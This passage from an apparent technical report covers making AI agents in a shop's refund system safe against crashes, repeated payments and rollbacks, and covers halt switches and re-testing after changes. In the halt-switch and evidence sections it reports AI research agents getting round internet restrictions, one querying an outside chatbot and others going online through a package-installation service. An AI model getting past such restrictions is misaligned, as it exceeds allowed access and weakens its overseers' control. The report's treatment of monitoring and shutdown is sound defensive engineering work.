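The key must be the same on both attempts, so the model shouldn't generate it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make transfers through a simulated bank that used each transfer's reference as the key for recognising repeats. In their example, the agent generates a random reference and sends 500 dollars to Bob. It then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, the model generates a new reference, and the bank pays Bob again. All ten trials with a restore produced a double payment, compared with none of the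 ten without a restore. The trials used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but any model that generates a new reference after a restore would cause the same problem.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that a program derive the key from the task's transaction number. For R2, the order number is a better choice, because a customer who submits two requests for one order would create two tasks and so two keys. The bank has to store keys for at least as long as the shop might retry. The bank's keys don't cover store credit, so the shop still needs its own check across all kinds of refund.

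### Resuming a run

In durable execution, a program records each completed step so that a failed run can resume where it stopped. Abnormal, an email security company, describes adopting this method for an agent that decides whether an email is a threat. At first, the Kafka message queue delivered each email as one job, and if anything failed, the agent restarted the whole investigation. That worked while investigations were short, but as they grew longer, every restart repeated more of the expensive model calls.

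The company moved its agents to Temporal, a system for durable execution. Temporal separates the workflow, which is the code that determines what happens next, from activities such as model requests and tool calls. It records the result of every activity. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning but supplies the recorded results, so execution resumes at the first unfinished activity. The recorded results include the model's outputs, so the rerun uses those outputs instead of repeating the requests and possibly getting different ones.

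Abnormal's account explains well why a growing agent needs checkpoints, though it is a company's description of its own system, not a controlled comparison. Its problem also differed from the shop's, because repeating an investigation mainly wastes money on model calls, while repeating a refund pays the customer twice.

Durable execution alone would not prevent that double payment. For order 4417, Temporal would supply the recorded approval and the model's decision to pay, but it would have no recorded result for the payment, so it would make the payment again. Abnormal notes that actions with effects outside the system may need an idempotency key.

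Companies that sell durable execution software also recommend it. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, a co-founder of Diagrid, which sells durable execution software, advises buyers to ask whether a failed agent resumes or starts over. Zheng and colleagues cite a Diagrid blog post as an industry study showing that three popular frameworks lack built-in protection against repeated actions.

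Tests by an independent researcher support part of the vendors' case. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared how five agent frameworks resume interrupted runs, using simple programs in place of a language model. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a pause for human input, but it did after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps although its documentation said it wouldn't. A pydantic-graph run that crashed mid-step couldn't resume. A team that moves a payment workflow from one framework to another may therefore lose a protection without warning.

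Khan also resumed the same paused LangGraph step twice, first answering yes and then no. LangGraph used the first answer both times. If the shop's manager approved a refund by mistake and staff rewound the case so the manager could refuse it, the framework would still apply the approval. The gate should therefore read approvals from the shop's own database and ignore any copy the framework has saved.

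Rewinding can also bring back an approval that someone has already used. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets permission to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, and uses the same permission to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the permission was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used permissions. R1 already limits this risk, because an approval for order 4417 doesn't cover any other order.

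None of these techniques guarantees that a recorded step was right. If the service agent recorded order 4471 instead of 4417 before the crash, the resumed run will continue with the wrong order, whereas starting again might have corrected the mistake by chance. A record can also be premature. *Tracking State Footprints* argues that outside services should confirm when an effect is final, not just that they accepted a request. If a shop records a refund as paid when the bank replies "accepted", and the bank rejects the payment an hour later, the customer would be left without the money.

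### Compensating for a completed step

When a step fails, the system may have to offset earlier steps that it can't erase. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the usual method to database research on sagas. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets it. *Accompanist* (2026) gives the example of a purchase in which one service reserves the product and another takes the payment. If the payment fails, the first service cancels the reservation. The intended guarantee is that either every step succeeds or the system rolls all of them back.

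That guarantee depends on each step having a compensating action that works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. The shop can release stock reserved for an exchange and cancel store credit until the customer spends it. It can't unsend a message promising a refund, but it can send a correction. It can ask a customer to return a mistaken bank payment, but the customer may refuse.

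Agents make compensation harder because nobody knows beforehand which steps they will take. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* explains that the system must find the compensating operation for each tool call and the inputs that operation needs, such as the bank's reference for the original payment. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so it can compensate for that step even if the original agent is no longer available. Such systems seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

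Compensation, like a late approval, can't repair a violation of R1, and it can also conflict with R2. Suppose the shop refunds 150 euros when it owed 130. If it recovers all 150, R2 forbids it from then paying the correct 130, because it has already refunded that order once. The shop could change R2 so that reversed refunds don't count, but it would be simpler to recover only the extra 20 euros.

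### Giving the work to another agent

When an agent in a multi-agent system fails, another can take over its goals. This differs from recovery in a single BDI agent, which switches plans after a failed step. Reassigning goals is common in work on robot teams, where the remaining robots can divide up the goals of one that has stopped responding. In *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents*, da Silva, Santos and colleagues combine BDI agents with continuous planning so that a team can adapt when something fails.

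For this to work, the system has to store goals somewhere other than in the failed agent, and it needs a way to detect the failure. A silent agent may just be slow, in which case it and its replacement could both do the same task. Two robots searching the same room waste some time, but two payment agents paying the same refund break R2, unless both have to use the same gate and key.

To replace a language-model agent, an operator can start another copy with the same prompt and tools, but the new copy also needs to know what the old one did. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving the new agent a record of the old one's completed and partial effects and letting it work out how to continue. This is a research proposal, and the paper leaves open how to recover given that agents behave unpredictably.

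For the shop, replaying recorded steps is better after an ordinary crash because no new decisions are needed. A fresh agent is more useful when the original path no longer works. If the warehouse system were down for a week, for example, a fresh agent could ask the delivery company for proof that the coat had arrived. It could also make new mistakes, so its payments would still have to go through the gate.

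### What a halt order stops

A gate blocks only what its rules forbid, so staff also need a way to stop agents that do something nobody foresaw. OpenAI introduced a central system for this in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's account of its safeguards from training to release, gives the same limit.

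*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops research jobs. Every job has an identification number, which it sends with each request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a halt order, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job, and if Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every job's requests. OpenAI doesn't rely on the jobs to stop themselves, because researchers change the jobs' code too often. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system uses a cache to handle the large number of checks. An agent that made a payment every five seconds could make seven more in that time.

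CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program around the model may keep running after a halt. If the shop's agents had already queued 40 refunds, an ordinary program could keep paying them after the model stopped. The shop should therefore also put a halt switch in the gate, and the gate should check it in the same indivisible step as the approval. No payment could then start after the gate recorded the halt, though the bank would still complete any payment it had already received.

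Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, an OpenAI research agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to question an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. A faster switch doesn't help while staff are unsure whether to use it, so the shop should decide in advance who may stop the agents and on what evidence.

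Staff will probably halt the system sooner if a false alarm is easy to recover from. For long-running tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that pauses the session and lets the user continue it after a false alarm. Durable execution would let the shop do the same, because a paused refund case could resume from its last recorded step. The program that sends refusals on day 13 should keep running during a halt, or the shop could miss its deadline. Staff may want to answer valid claims by hand before day 13.

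### Which evidence a change makes out of date

A new model can fail in ways that the old tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After changing the model, the shop should therefore add new test cases as well as repeat the old ones. If the new model holds longer conversations or makes more tool calls, the new cases should cover those.

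| Change | Evidence to renew | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All tests of agent behaviour, including safe success, wrongful refusals and deliberate attacks | The proofs about the gate, and crash tests that use no model |
| Prompt | Tests of that agent and of whole refund cases | The same proofs and crash tests |
| Tool | The check that no route to the money bypasses the gate, crash tests of the tool, and whole refund cases | The proof of R1, if the new tool can't move money or must use the gate |
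| Policy, such as a lower limit for approval | The contract, the formula and its test traces, the gate's code and proof, the prompts and the expected test results | Evidence for rules that the change doesn't affect |
| Agent framework | Tests of crashes, pauses and resumption, and of whole refund cases | The proof of R1, if the payment program runs outside the framework |
| Payment program | Its proof, and tests of crashes and simultaneous requests | Tests of behaviour that doesn't involve payments |

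Swapping the model does not affect the halt switch, the refusal on day 13 or the proofs about the gate, because all three depend only on ordinary programs. Khan's results also stay valid after a model swap, but a framework update may invalidate them. Two of the LangGraph faults that Khan examined appeared in one series of releases and were gone by a later one.

A new model can still expose an assumption that was already false. A more capable agent might find a way to issue refunds that its predecessor never tried. In July 2026, for example, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI research models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet reached it through an internal service for installing software packages. So the shop should count violations of R1 and R2 again after a model swap, even though the proof hasn't changed.

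Reusing recorded runs can reduce the work in some of this testing. *AgentSPEX* (2026) describes a system that loads the first steps of an earlier run and then continues live. If the shop changed only the instruction for asking the manager, it could reuse the recorded conversation with the customer and test what happens from there. The developers could then more easily attribute a difference to the new instruction, although they would still need several live runs. This wouldn't work for a change to the service agent's first question, because the customer's recorded answers might no longer fit.

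Some refund cases will be under way when a change takes effect. Temporal can resume a run only if the workflow code produces the same steps from the same recorded history. If developers add a step while a customer's coat is in the post, the new code may not match that case's record. The shop can let old cases finish on the old workflow, but when a policy changes, it still has to decide whether the new policy applies to them. If it lowers the approval limit from 200 to 150 euros while a claim for 180 is waiting, the contract should specify which limit applies. If the new limit applies to every case, the gate has to look up the limit at the moment of payment, because the old workflow may still contain the old limit.
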